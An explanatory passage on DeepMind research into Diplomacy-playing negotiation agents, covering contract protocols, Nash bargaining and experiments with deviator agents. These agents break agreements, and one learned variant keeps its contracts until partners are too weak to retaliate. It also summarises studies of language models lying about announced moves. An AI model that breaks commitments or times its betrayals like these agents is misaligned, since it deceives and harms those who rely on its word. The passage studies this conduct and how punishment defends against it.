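Here πᵢ(a | s) is the probability the network originally gave to move *a* in position *s*, and π′ᵢ is the restricted policy. Suppose Italy has only its army in Piedmont, and the network gives a 50% probability to attacking Marseilles, 30% to holding and 20% to moving to Tyrolia. If a contract rules out the attack, the program divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, giving 60% for holding and 40% for Tyrolia.

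With restricted policies, the program can estimate what a contract is worth to player *i*:

Vᵢᴰ(s) = E[ Vᵢ( T(s, a) ) ]

As before, T gives the next position, Vᵢ is player *i*'s estimated chance of winning from it, and E is an average. In this formula, *a* stands for the orders of all seven players. The program draws the two partners' orders from their restricted policies and the other five players' orders from their ordinary policies. It estimates the average from a sample of simulated turns.

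In these first experiments every contract was binding. A Baseline Negotiator always keeps its contracts and assumes that its partners will too.

### Peace by mutual proposal

The agents also need a protocol, a set of rules for making offers and reaching agreement. Kramár and colleagues tried two. In the simpler one, the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract in a given position. Each player decides whether to propose it, and it takes effect if both propose it.

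The researchers used a Peace contract for Diplomacy. It forbids each partner to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or to help any other unit do any of these things. For example, if France had a peace with Italy, it could not support an Austrian attack on Venice.

An agent decides whether to propose peace with an algorithm called Restriction Simulation Sampling. If the agent plays France and is considering peace with Italy, it goes through these steps:

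1. Draw several sets of orders for all seven players from their ordinary policies.
2. Simulate the next turn for each set, and average France's estimated chance of winning. This is France's value without the contract.
3. Go back to the same sets and find the French and Italian orders that would break the peace. Replace them with new draws that respect it, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Simulate these turns and average again. This is France's value with the contract.
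5. Propose peace if the second average is higher.

The following table works through this with three samples and invented values.

| Orders drawn without a contract | France's value | Orders after redrawing | France's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy attacks Marseilles | 0.14 | Italy holds | 0.20 |
| Neither attacks the other | 0.18 | No change | 0.18 |
| France attacks Piedmont | 0.19 | France holds | 0.17 |
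| Average | 0.170 | | 0.183 |

France proposes peace because it gains more from Italy's restraint than it loses by giving up its own attack. Italy runs the same calculation with its own values. If Italy expects to do better without the contract, it makes no proposal and both remain free to attack.

Reusing the samples makes the comparison more reliable. In the second row, peace changes nothing, so the two values are identical. If the program had drawn all new orders for the turn with the contract, Germany or Russia might have acted differently, and the program would have counted any resulting change in value as an effect of the peace.

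After negotiating, the agent chooses its orders with Sampled Best Response, the search it used in silent play, but draws its own candidate moves and its partner's likely moves from the restricted policies. A peace contract can therefore change what France does elsewhere. In the previous section's example, France kept its army in Marseilles because one of the three samples had Italy attacking there. Under a peace contract, the program would redraw that Italian order. If Italy held instead, keeping the army in Marseilles would average 0.20 and sending it to Spain would average about 0.207, so France would send it to Spain.

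Players can make peace with several neighbours in the same turn, and must then obey all the restrictions at once. But Restriction Simulation Sampling evaluates each contract as if it were the only one. France may value peace with Italy because it can then attack Germany, and peace with Germany because it can then attack Italy. If France proposes both and both neighbours agree, it ends up with fewer useful moves than it had in either calculation.

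### Agreeing on exact moves

A Peace contract can stop Italy from attacking France, but it can't make Italy support a French army. Kramár and colleagues designed the Propose-Choose protocol for contracts that fix every order both partners will give. Such a contract could commit a French army in Burgundy to attack Munich and an Italian army in Tyrolia to support that attack, which guarantees that the support matches the move.

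Each player first proposes at most one contract to each of the other six. A player may therefore have up to 12 contracts to choose from, six it proposed and six it received. It then chooses one. Two players have an agreement only if both choose the same contract.

This rule can leave two willing partners without a deal, for instance if France chooses the contract that Italy proposed while Italy chooses the one that France proposed. The researchers therefore let a player indicate that it would accept either of the two contracts with its chosen partner. If both players do so but prefer different contracts, the program picks one at random.

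Each player can have at most one contract per turn, so the seven players can make at most three contracts, and at least one player always has none. France therefore has to compete with other players for a contract with Italy. If France proposes one that gives itself nearly all the benefit, Italy will probably choose another player's.

### Building and scoring an offer

The number of possible contracts is enormous. Two players with ten units each, and so about 10¹⁴ possible order sheets each, have about 10²⁸ possible contracts that fix every order. An algorithm called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling looks at a small selection of them. To prepare an offer from France to Italy, it does the following:

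1. Draw many possible order sheets for France and for Italy from the policy network.
2. Find the sheet that looks best for France alone and the one that looks best for Italy alone. Simulate the turn with both, and take the resulting values as a first estimate of what each player gets without a deal.
3. Rate all the sheets again, this time counting the benefit to both players, and keep the best few for each side.
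4. Combine every French sheet on this shortlist with every Italian one. Ten of each, for example, would make 100 candidate contracts.
5. Simulate the next turn under each contract to estimate what both players would get, and score the contract on their gains.
6. Do the same for the other pairs of players, use the results to revise everyone's no-deal values, and offer Italy the contract that now has the highest score.

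The rating in step 3 adds a fraction, β, of Italy's expected value to France's. β lies between 0 and 1, and a higher β favours moves that are good for Italy. If the rating counted only France's expected value, the program would rarely shortlist a move that helps Italy but leaves France worse off.

The program also adjusts for differences in strength, because otherwise weak players' preferences would have little effect on the result. If France has a 30% chance of winning without a deal and Italy has 10%, the program multiplies Italy's value by three before applying β. Raising Italy's chance by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, then counts as much as raising France's from 30% to 33%.

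When the program draws up this shortlist, it hasn't yet paired French order sheets with Italian ones, so it tests each French sheet against the moves Italy would ordinarily make. French support for an unusual Italian move will look worthless in most of these simulations, because Italy seldom makes that move. The method is therefore more likely to find ways for France to help with moves Italy often makes anyway than to find a joint attack that neither player would have considered without negotiating.

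### The Nash bargaining solution

The score in step 5 comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for choosing among the deals open to two parties. It starts with a no-deal baseline for each side, the value that side expects if the two make no deal with each other. The rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the gains over these baselines:

score = (d₁ − q₁) × (d₂ − q₂)

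Here d₁ and d₂ are what the two sides get from the deal, q₁ and q₂ are their baselines, and a loss counts as a gain of zero.

In an invented example, France and Italy each have a 0.14 chance of winning if they make no deal, and the program has found four possible contracts.

| Contract | France | Italy | Score if Italy's baseline is 0.14 | Score if Italy's baseline is 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
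| A | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| D | 0.155 | 0.19 | 0.00075 | 0.00045 |

With both baselines at 0.14, contract B scores highest, at 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Contract A has the largest total, but Italy would do worse under it than with no deal, so it has no reason to accept. Contract D also has a slightly larger total than B, but it scores lower, at 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00075, because France gains only 0.015 from it.

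Kramár and colleagues give three reasons for using the rule. It never picks a deal if another available deal is better for both sides, which is why B beats C. If the available deals are symmetrical between the two players, it gives both the same gain. It also doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains. If Italy's values were all ten times as large, every score would be too, and the same deal would win. This is useful when one partner is much stronger than the other, because a weak player's gains are small in absolute terms.

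The researchers also had a practical reason. An agreement needs both players to choose it, and a lopsided offer is likely to fail.

### How a rival offer changes the terms

The no-deal baseline is harder to estimate in Diplomacy than in a two-player negotiation, because if Italy makes no deal with France, it can still make one with Austria. Negotiators call a party's best option if a deal fails its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement").

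Suppose Italy could get a contract with Austria that gives it a 0.16 chance of winning. Its baseline for the talks with France rises from 0.14 to 0.16, as in the last column of the table. Contract B now scores 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 and D scores 0.015 × 0.03 = 0.00045, so the agents choose D. Italy's value rises from 0.17 to 0.19 and France's falls from 0.17 to 0.155. Italy gets these better terms only because its alternative has improved, since the contracts available with France are the same and it hasn't agreed to anything with Austria. The choice switches from B to D when Italy's baseline passes 0.15, where both contracts score 0.0006.

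The deal with Austria only counts as an alternative if Austria would want it too, which depends on Austria's other options. The program therefore simulates bargaining among all seven players. In each round, it assumes that every pair would settle on the contract with the highest Nash score, given the current baselines. It then calculates how well each player in each pair could do with a different partner. These results become the new baselines, which may change the best contract for some pairs, so the program repeats the process.

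This process can get stuck in a loop. If France and Austria both want a deal with Italy, the simulation may switch Italy back and forth between them as the baselines change. To prevent this, the researchers added a damping factor, which moves each baseline only part of the way towards its new value.

Each agent does all of this in its own program before it sends any proposal. France improves its offer because its simulation includes the deal between Italy and Austria. Italy doesn't have to mention that deal, and it can't bluff about it, because the protocol has no message for claiming that another player has offered more.

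After the proposals are made, each agent calculates their Nash scores using the same baselines. It finds the highest-scoring contract with each possible partner, then chooses the one that is best for itself. For example, if France would get 0.17 from its highest-scoring contract with Italy and 0.18 from the one with Germany, it chooses Germany. If no contract has a positive score, the agent chooses the one that is best for itself from any that it still expects to be better than no deal with that partner.

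### How much the negotiators gained

Kramár and colleagues tested the Baseline Negotiators against silent agents in seven-player games with one to six negotiators. All the agents used the same policy network and the same search for choosing moves, so they differed only in whether they could make contracts. The researchers measured the win-rate ratio, which is the negotiators' average win rate divided by the silent agents', over 10,000 games.

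The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, which makes sense because the number of possible contract partners for each one rises from zero when it is alone to five when there are six. The highest ratios should come from games with six negotiators and one silent agent.

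The ratios make the negotiators' gain look larger than it was. If the seven players' win rates add up to 100%, the ratios for six negotiators convert as follows:

| Protocol | Win-rate ratio | Each of the six negotiators | The silent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Proposal | 1.56 | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Propose-Choose | 2.49 | 15.6% | 6.3% |

Seven equal players would each win 14.3% of the time. Under Propose-Choose, each of the six negotiators gains only 1.3 percentage points over that, while the silent agent loses 8 points, more than half its chance of winning. Most of the ratio between their win rates comes from the silent agent's loss, which is divided among the six negotiators as gains.

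The six negotiating agents could hardly have gained much more, because together they can't win more than 100% of the games. Even if the silent agent never won, their average win rate would be at most 16.7%. If all seven could negotiate, the average would return to 14.3%. An agent that can't make contracts is at a disadvantage against those that can, and the disadvantage is greatest when every other agent can.

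The outsider probably suffers because other players can coordinate attacks on it and because it is the only player whose territory no contract ever protects. Under Mutual Proposal, an agent at peace with all its other neighbours may have only the outsider left to attack.

The larger ratio under Propose-Choose suggests that joint moves are worth more than promises not to attack. But the protocols also differ in how many partners an agent can have contracts with at once (several under Mutual Proposal, one under Propose-Choose) and in the algorithm the agents use. Kramár and colleagues also point out that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than Peace.

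In the Propose-Choose games, the negotiators also knew which players were silent and did not consider them as contract partners. This was reasonable, since an agent that picked a silent partner would have wasted its only contract of the turn, but it meant the negotiators did not have to find out who could make a deal.

A bigger advantage was that every negotiator used the same networks and algorithm, so France's estimate of what a contract was worth to Italy was close to Italy's own. Entrants in the 2017 competition had to negotiate with programs that other designers had written, with their own rules for valuing a deal. DeepMind's agents would probably have reached fewer agreements with such programs, or with people, because they would more often have misjudged what the other side wanted.

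The value network may also have limited the negotiators. It learned to judge positions by training on games without contracts, so it estimates each player's chances as if nobody will make another deal. An Italian army in Piedmont is a serious danger to France in such a game, but less of one if the two players are likely to renew their peace every turn. The network can't take that into account. Kramár and colleagues recognise the general problem, that they designed the agents' play separately from their negotiation, and suggest developing the two together.

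## What agents gain by breaking contracts, and what punishment does

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break contracts, which was impossible in the experiments described so far. Agents still negotiated through the Mutual Proposal or Propose-Choose protocol, but afterwards they could order any legal move. Contracts were now cheap talk, meaning that each partner knew what the other had agreed to do, but neither was bound to do it.

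The researchers did not change the Baseline Negotiators, which keep every contract and expect their partners to do the same. The new agents, called deviators, use the same negotiation algorithms, so they make and accept the same offers. They differ only in how they choose their orders after negotiating, so a partner can't tell a deviator from a Baseline Negotiator until the deviator breaks a contract.

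### Two kinds of deviator

The Simple Deviator ignores its contracts when it moves, which Bachrach and Kramár describe as "forgetting" them. It chooses its orders as a silent agent does, with Sampled Best Response and everyone's ordinary policies.

A Simple Deviator can keep a contract by chance. This is probably common with a Peace contract, because many good moves don't attack the partner. It must be rare under Propose-Choose, where contracts fix every order, because all the orders the deviator freely chooses would have to match the agreed ones.

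The Simple Deviator also ignores what the contract implies about its partner. After making peace with France, an Italian Simple Deviator may still keep an army at home for defense, even if France is a Baseline Negotiator and will not attack.

The Conditional Deviator does use this information. When it has a contract, it chooses its orders as follows:

1. Draw several sets of orders for the other six players. For any player it has a contract with, draw only orders that keep the contract.
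2. Draw candidate order sheets for itself from its ordinary policy, and find the one with the highest average value against those samples.
3. Draw more candidates from the restricted policy, which obeys all its contracts, and find the best of these.
4. Play the candidate from step 2 if its average is higher. Otherwise, play the one from step 3 and keep the contracts.

Without step 3, the agent would almost always break its contracts under Propose-Choose. There are so many possible order sheets that an unrestricted sample would rarely include the one it had agreed to play, so the agent could not notice that keeping the contract was its best option.

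The Burgundy example shows how the comparison works. France and Italy have made peace, and Italy is a Conditional Deviator. Its army in Piedmont can break the contract by attacking Marseilles or keep it by moving to Tyrolia. The program samples three sets of French orders, all of which respect the peace. The values in this example are invented estimates of Italy's chance of winning.

| France's sampled orders | Italy attacks Marseilles | Italy moves to Tyrolia |
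|---|---|---|
| Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles to Spain | Italy enters Marseilles: 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Marseilles to Burgundy, Paris supports | Italy enters Marseilles: 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles supports | Bounce in Marseilles: 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Italy attacks because it expects to gain 0.03 by breaking the contract. The rule has no minimum, so Italy would also have attacked for an expected gain of 0.001. The rule accounts for France's reaction on later turns only as far as the value network does, and that network learned from games without contracts.

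A Conditional Deviator will sometimes break a contract that it would have done better to keep, because a very small expected gain may not be real. Under Propose-Choose, the program compares the best of many order sheets that the contract doesn't restrict with the single one it agreed to. It estimates each value roughly from a few samples, and the highest of many rough estimates tends to be too high.

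### How much the deviators won

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six deviators, filling the remaining places with Baseline Negotiators. They tested both kinds of deviator under both protocols, with 10,000 games for each setting. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

What these ratios mean for each player depends on the number of deviators. Converted to win rates in the same way as the negotiators' results, ratios of 2 and 3 give:

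| Deviators in the game | Ratio of 2: each deviator | Ratio of 2: each honest agent | Ratio of 3: each deviator | Ratio of 3: each honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 15.4% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |

At a ratio of 3, a lone deviator wins a third of its games, more than twice the 14.3% it would win if all seven players were equal. When six agents deviate, the same ratio means that each gains only about 1.5 percentage points over that baseline, while the one honest agent loses about 9. Chance can't explain ratios of this size, because over 10,000 games it would rarely change a player's win rate by as much as one percentage point.

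### Why breaking a contract pays

A Baseline Negotiator that signs a contract with a deviator is worse off in two ways. It gives up some of its own moves, so it can't attack the deviator. It also expects the deviator to give up moves in return, so it stops defending against those moves.

The second effect can leave it worse off than if it had never negotiated. In the earlier example, a peace contract with Italy led France to send its Marseilles army to Spain. If Italy attacks anyway, and Germany moves to Burgundy on the same turn, Italy enters Marseilles unopposed and France's chance of winning falls to 0.07. It would have been 0.14 if the army had stayed in Marseilles.

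Both kinds of deviator benefit from this, because it depends only on what the victim does. The Conditional Deviator also benefits from knowing something about its honest partner's orders before it writes its own, which stay secret. After a Peace contract, it knows that France won't attack it, and under Propose-Choose it knows every order France will give.

Under Mutual Proposal, a Conditional Deviator probably underestimates what it can gain by breaking a contract. When Italy is the deviator and has agreed to peace with France, it predicts France's orders by sampling from a policy that excludes attacks on Italy but is otherwise unchanged. The real France also runs a search that assumes Italy will keep the peace, so it is more likely to leave Marseilles empty than Italy predicts.

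The advantage is also partly due to how gullible the victims are. A Baseline Negotiator has no memory of broken contracts. If Italy breaks a peace agreement by taking Marseilles this turn, France will still consider peace with Italy next turn and plan on Italy keeping the new agreement. Few human players would do that, so the ratios of two to three probably overstate what constant betrayal would gain against people.

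A more cunning deviator, however, could gain more than these did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Meta's Cicero, describes how a human betrayer often prepares the position in advance and hides the plan behind carefully worded messages. DeepMind's deviators choose each contract by estimating what it would be worth if both sides kept it, and look for a better move only after signing. An agent that proposed a contract to draw the French army out of Marseilles would probably do better.

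Deviators also sign contracts with each other, and the Conditional Deviator is then wrong to assume that its partner will keep the agreement. If France is a Conditional Deviator too, each side expects the other to keep the peace, and both may leave a province undefended while attacking the other. The same assumption appears in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of language models that announce their moves in simple games and then choose whether to follow through. The study measures a player's potential gain from lying by the payoff from its best move if everyone else does what they announced. Some lies hurt both the liar and the group, and the study suggests that some of these may be failed attempts to take advantage of the others.

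### Refusing to deal with a deviator

Kramár and colleagues designed two types of defensive agent. Both behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, so they get all the benefits of negotiating if everyone keeps their contracts.

Binary Negotiators use the milder defence. After every contract, they check their partner's orders. If the partner has broken the contract, they make no more proposals to it and accept none from it for the rest of the game. They still deal with everyone else, and they don't try to harm the deviator.

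The researchers tested this defence against Conditional Deviators, again with one to six deviators per game. Under both protocols, the deviators' advantage was much smaller than against Baseline Negotiators. In some settings the Binary Negotiators won more often than the deviators, but the deviators could still have an advantage when there were few Binary Negotiators.

The results with silent agents suggest why the number of deviators matters. A lone deviator can break a contract with each of six Binary Negotiators at most once. After that, none of them will make a deal with it, but they can still deal with each other. It is then in the same position as the lone silent agent in the earlier experiment, which won only about 6.3% of its games under Propose-Choose, except that the deviator keeps whatever it gained from its breaches.

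With six deviators and one Binary Negotiator, the Binary Negotiator is the one left out. The deviators keep signing contracts with each other because they never refuse a partner for breaking one. The Binary Negotiator gradually runs out of partners and ends up with no contracts, while the deviators still have theirs, though these are worth less than honest ones.

### Punishing a deviator

Sanctioning Agents respond more aggressively. Once a partner has broken a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent looks for moves that lower that partner's chance of winning as well as moves that raise its own. For the rest of the game, it ranks its possible moves by

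score = Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the agent's estimated chance of winning after the move, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is the weight the agent gives to punishment. If α is 0, the agent behaves like a Baseline Negotiator. As α becomes very large, only the deviator's defeat counts. DeepMind's researchers set α to 1.

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent has two moves available, with these invented values:

| Move | Own chance | Deviator's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 1 |
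|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Y | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

At α = 0 the agent plays X, and at α = 1 it plays Y, which lowers its own chance of winning by 0.02 and the deviator's by 0.10. The two moves tie at α = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. At any higher value of α, the agent punishes the deviator by playing Y.

α is the most the agent will lower its own chance for each unit of harm to the deviator. With α at 1, the agent will give up a lot. It would still prefer Y if that move left its own chance at 0.11, even though X would give it 0.20.

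If several partners have broken contracts with a Sanctioning Agent, it subtracts all their chances of winning from its own. It also uses this modified score when deciding whether to propose peace and when choosing a contract under Propose-Choose, but not when preparing its own offers under that protocol. After Italy breaks a contract with France, for example, France may choose a deal with Austria partly because that deal will hurt Italy. But a Sanctioning Agent always keeps its own contracts, so France can't break an agreement with Austria to hurt Italy.

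Sanctioning was a much stronger defence than refusing to deal. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators (at least four to three in a seven-player game), each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

### Why punishment works best in a majority

Kramár and colleagues found that sanctions work when enough players use them. Part of the reason must be military, since one hostile neighbour is easier to hold off than four. The number of Sanctioning Agents also determines who benefits from each act of punishment.

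Because the game is zero-sum, whatever the deviator loses goes to other players. When the agent in the example plays Y instead of X, the deviator loses 0.10 and the agent loses 0.02, so the other five players gain 0.12 between them. Suppose they share it equally, at 0.024 each. The table shows how one such act changes the total chances of the two groups.

| Deviators in the game | Sanctioning Agents | Change for all Sanctioning Agents together | Change for all deviators together |
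|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.052 | −0.052 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.020 | +0.020 |

If there is only one deviator, the players who gain from its punishment are all Sanctioning Agents. But a lone Sanctioning Agent that punishes one of six deviators weakens that one and strengthens the other five. The invented numbers illustrate why the same rule can help a large group of punishers and hurt a lone one. They can't be used to predict exactly when sanctions become worthwhile, because that also depends on how much the deviators gain by breaking contracts.

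The scoring formula leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose every deviator in the game has broken a contract with agent *i*, and α is 1. The agent then maximises its own chance minus the deviators' combined chance. Because all the chances add up to 1, this is the same as

score = 2Vᵢ + Vₕ − 1

where Vₕ is the combined chance of the other players that are not deviators. The agent therefore ranks its moves as if it valued each of those players' chances half as much as its own. A group of Sanctioning Agents that have all suffered breaches will favour moves that help each other, even without any agreement to work together.

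If all six opponents of a lone Sanctioning Agent have broken a contract with it, nobody is left to include in Vₕ, and the score becomes 2Vᵢ − 1. The move with the highest score is then the one that gives the agent the best chance of winning, so it chooses its moves exactly as it would if it weren't trying to punish anyone.

### Who pays for punishment

In the example, the punisher loses 0.02 and five other players benefit. Each of them would prefer that somebody else did the punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. It studies language models in a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot. Players who join a group with sanctions can pay one token to take three from another member. Punishment may persuade players to contribute, but whoever pays for it would do better if another member paid instead.

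DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents don't face this choice, because their rule makes them punish however much it hurts them. The researchers later tested whether the agents would keep punishing if they could learn to stop.

The Conditional Deviators can't change their behaviour. They don't take future punishment into account or become more careful after it starts. The experiment therefore shows that sanctions make breaking contracts unprofitable, but it can't show that sanctions lead an agent to keep its contracts, because that would require a deviator that can adapt.

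*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) instead describes agents that track how often another agent defects, or fails to cooperate, and adjust their punishment accordingly. If punishment doesn't reduce the defections, the agent treats further punishment as wasteful. Such an agent might soon give up on punishing a Conditional Deviator, which would keep breaking contracts regardless. In Diplomacy that could be a mistake, because punishment can take supply centres from the deviator and leave it with fewer units for its next attack.

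### What the punishers are allowed to know

The defensive agents also have an easier job than most people who try to enforce a promise. Players reveal all their orders at the end of each turn, so the victim can see every breach and who committed it. A contract lists exactly which moves it permits, so the program only has to check whether the partner's move is on the list.

The check also covers only orders, not their results. Suppose Italy agrees to support a French attack on Munich and gives the order, but an Austrian attack cancels the support. France's attack may fail, but Italy has kept its contract, so France has no reason to punish it.

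Promises between human players are often much vaguer than the agents' contracts. If Italy tells France that it has "no plans in the west" and attacks Marseilles two turns later, France can't be sure whether Italy lied or changed its mind. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* points out that a message can deceive without containing an outright lie. A defence that responds only to broken contracts would miss such messages.

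Wrongly detecting a breach would be especially harmful for DeepMind's defensive agents because they respond to a breach for the rest of the game. Suppose an agent had a 1% chance of making this mistake each time its partner kept a contract. Over 20 contracts, it would have about an 18% chance of turning against a partner that had kept them all. If that partner were a Sanctioning Agent, it would not retaliate as long as the first agent kept its own contracts, but the two would lose most of what they could have gained by cooperating. DeepMind's agents can use such a harsh rule because they never make this mistake.

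In the games used for *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, agents may see only part of their surroundings and can punish only those agents within view. A deviator could therefore avoid punishment by staying out of sight, which is impossible on a Diplomacy board.

Even an agent that can see what everyone did may punish the wrong player. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models played a game in which they chose how much to contribute and could punish one another. Such punishment helps sustain cooperation in human groups, but the models tended to punish players who had contributed more, and being able to punish did not increase cooperation. The slope relating a player's contribution to the punishment it received was 0.62 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 for one with 7 billion and 0.41 for one with 14 billion.

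Revenge does not seem to explain the pattern. The researchers found almost no correlation (−0.13 to +0.12) between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Wording did not explain the pattern either, as it persisted when they called the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction". These are small models, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. But DeepMind's agents could not have made this error at any size, because DeepMind's researchers programmed the rule for choosing whom to punish.

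## When a tuned agent still breaks its contracts, and whether punishment lasts

Conditional Deviators do badly against a majority of Sanctioning Agents partly because they cheat for any expected gain, however small, and so make enemies early. Kramár and colleagues built another agent, the Learned Deviator, to see what a patient cheat could achieve. It keeps all its contracts until a breach looks both profitable and safe.

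### Waiting for the right moment

Sanctioning Agents punish a breach for the rest of the game, so a deviator can surprise each of them only once and has to choose when. Kramár and colleagues simplified that choice by having the deviator look at only two numbers each turn.

The immediate deviation gain, φ, is how much the agent's chance of winning would rise if it broke its contracts now:

φ = Qᵢ(c*) − Qᵢ(c′)

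Here c* is the best move the search finds when it ignores the agent's own promises, c′ is the best move that keeps them, and Qᵢ is the agent's average estimated chance of winning after a move. Both estimates assume the agent's partners will keep their contracts. The Conditional Deviator makes the same comparison and breaks its contracts whenever φ is above zero.

The remaining opponent strength, ψ, is a rough measure of how much the agent could lose through retaliation:

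ψ = min( Qⱼ(c*), 1 − Qᵢ(c*) − Qⱼ(c*) )

Here *j* is the agent's strongest contract partner that turn, and Qⱼ(c*) is that partner's estimated chance of winning after the breach. The other term is the combined chance of the remaining five players. The agent uses the smaller of the two.

If the strongest partner is weak, none of the partners can do much damage, so ψ is low. ψ is also low if the strongest partner is so strong that the other five players hardly matter. For example, if only France and Italy can still win, whatever hurts Italy already helps France, so Italy loses nothing by provoking France.

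The Learned Deviator has one threshold for φ and another for ψ. It plays exactly like a Baseline Negotiator until the first turn on which φ is above its threshold and ψ is below its threshold. From then on, it plays like a Conditional Deviator.

In the following positions, Italy is the Learned Deviator and France is its strongest partner. All the values are invented, including the thresholds of 0.05 for φ and 0.10 for ψ.

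| Position | Italy if it keeps its contracts | Italy if it breaks them | France after the breach | Other five after the breach | φ | ψ | Italy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Keep |
| Middle, France strong | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.25 | Keep |
| Late, France weak | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Break |
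| Late, only France and Italy strong | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Break |

A Conditional Deviator would break its contracts in all four positions.

### What the agent learned

The researchers chose the Learned Deviator's two thresholds with a grid search. They tested each candidate pair in over 40,000 games, with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, and kept the pair that did best. The policy and value networks stayed frozen throughout, and the agent doesn't change its thresholds during or between games, so despite its name it doesn't improve with experience.

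For these tests, the researchers halved the number of candidate moves and simulated turns in the search, presumably to save computing time. This made the estimates of φ rougher, so some breaches that cleared the threshold were probably mistakes.

The grid search also covered only one kind of strategy, in which the agent behaves honestly until some point and then cheats whenever that seems advantageous. Better strategies may exist. A Sanctioning Agent retaliates only for breaches of its own contracts, so a deviator could betray one weak partner and keep dealing honestly with the others. The Learned Deviator can't do this, because after its first breach it becomes willing to cheat everyone.

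### A very small advantage

Even with the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator won only slightly more often than the Sanctioning Agents. The win rates in this table are calculated on the assumption that every game has exactly one winner.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Learned Deviator's win rate | 14.49% | 14.41% |
| Each Sanctioning Agent's win rate | 14.25% | 14.27% |
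| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An agent that never cheated would win one game in seven, or 14.29%. Against that baseline, the Learned Deviator gets about one extra win per 480 games under Mutual Proposal and about one per 820 under Propose-Choose. Conditional Deviators, by comparison, won two to three times as often as partners that never punished them.

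The true advantage may be even smaller. In 40,000 games, chance can shift the measured advantage of one pair of thresholds up or down by about 2.8 percentage points, more than either result. The researchers also chose the best of many pairs, and selecting the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the advantage. Still, a small gain is plausible, since a breach near the end can decide the game before anyone has time to respond.

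The timing of the breaches is clearer evidence that punishment works. On average, the agent broke contracts about four-fifths of the way through the game or later, with fewer than 20 turns left. If breaking them early had helped the agent, the grid search should have favoured thresholds that allowed it.

Kramár and colleagues find it striking that human players sometimes follow a similar strategy, keeping their promises until a decisive breach late in the game. They suggest that the design of Diplomacy rewards this strategy. That seems right, but the agent also resembles these players partly because the researchers gave it a rule for waiting until its partners were too weak to retaliate.

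### Why winning after a breach proves little

The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with about a seventh of all its games. This doesn't show that breaking contracts made it win, because it only breaks them in certain positions, and it is probably already strong in most of them.

An agent can break a contract on turn 82 only if it has survived that long. The breach must also raise its chance of winning by more than a set threshold, which a strong player can do more easily. To gain 5 percentage points, an agent with a 2% chance of winning would have to more than triple it, while an agent with a 50% chance would have to raise it by only a tenth.

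The small overall advantage gives a way to estimate how much the breaches themselves contributed. Until the first breach, all seven agents play by the same rules, so the Learned Deviator can only gain its advantage in games where it cheats. Under Mutual Proposal, it wins 0.21 percentage points more of its games than it would by never cheating. How much each breach is worth then depends on how often it happens:

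| Share of games with a breach | Average gain from cheating in those games | Win rate in the same games without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.4 points | 42.7% |
| 5% | 4.2 points | 48.9% |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 51.0% |

Kramár and colleagues say that few games had a breach. If those games made up 5% of the total, the agent would have won nearly half of them by keeping its word. This calculation assumes the 1.7% advantage is accurate. If the true advantage is smaller, so is the gain from cheating.

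A more direct test would be to replay each position many times from just before the breach, with the agent breaking its contracts in half the games and keeping them in the rest.

### Keeping contracts and being honest

Kramár and colleagues write that the Learned Deviator's high rate of compliance makes "the communication in these games almost entirely truthful". This is correct in one sense, because an agent can communicate only that it agrees to a contract, and its messages are true if it then does what it agreed to do.

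But a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. Suppose that in every game an agent makes one contract on each of 100 turns, keeps 99 and breaks the last to take its partner's home centres. It keeps 99% of its contracts but betrays a partner in every game. The partner needs to know what the agent will do when it would gain by breaking a contract, and can't learn this from most of the 99 kept contracts if the agent had nothing to gain by breaking them. This must often be true of Peace contracts, because an agent at peace with France frequently has better moves than attacking France.

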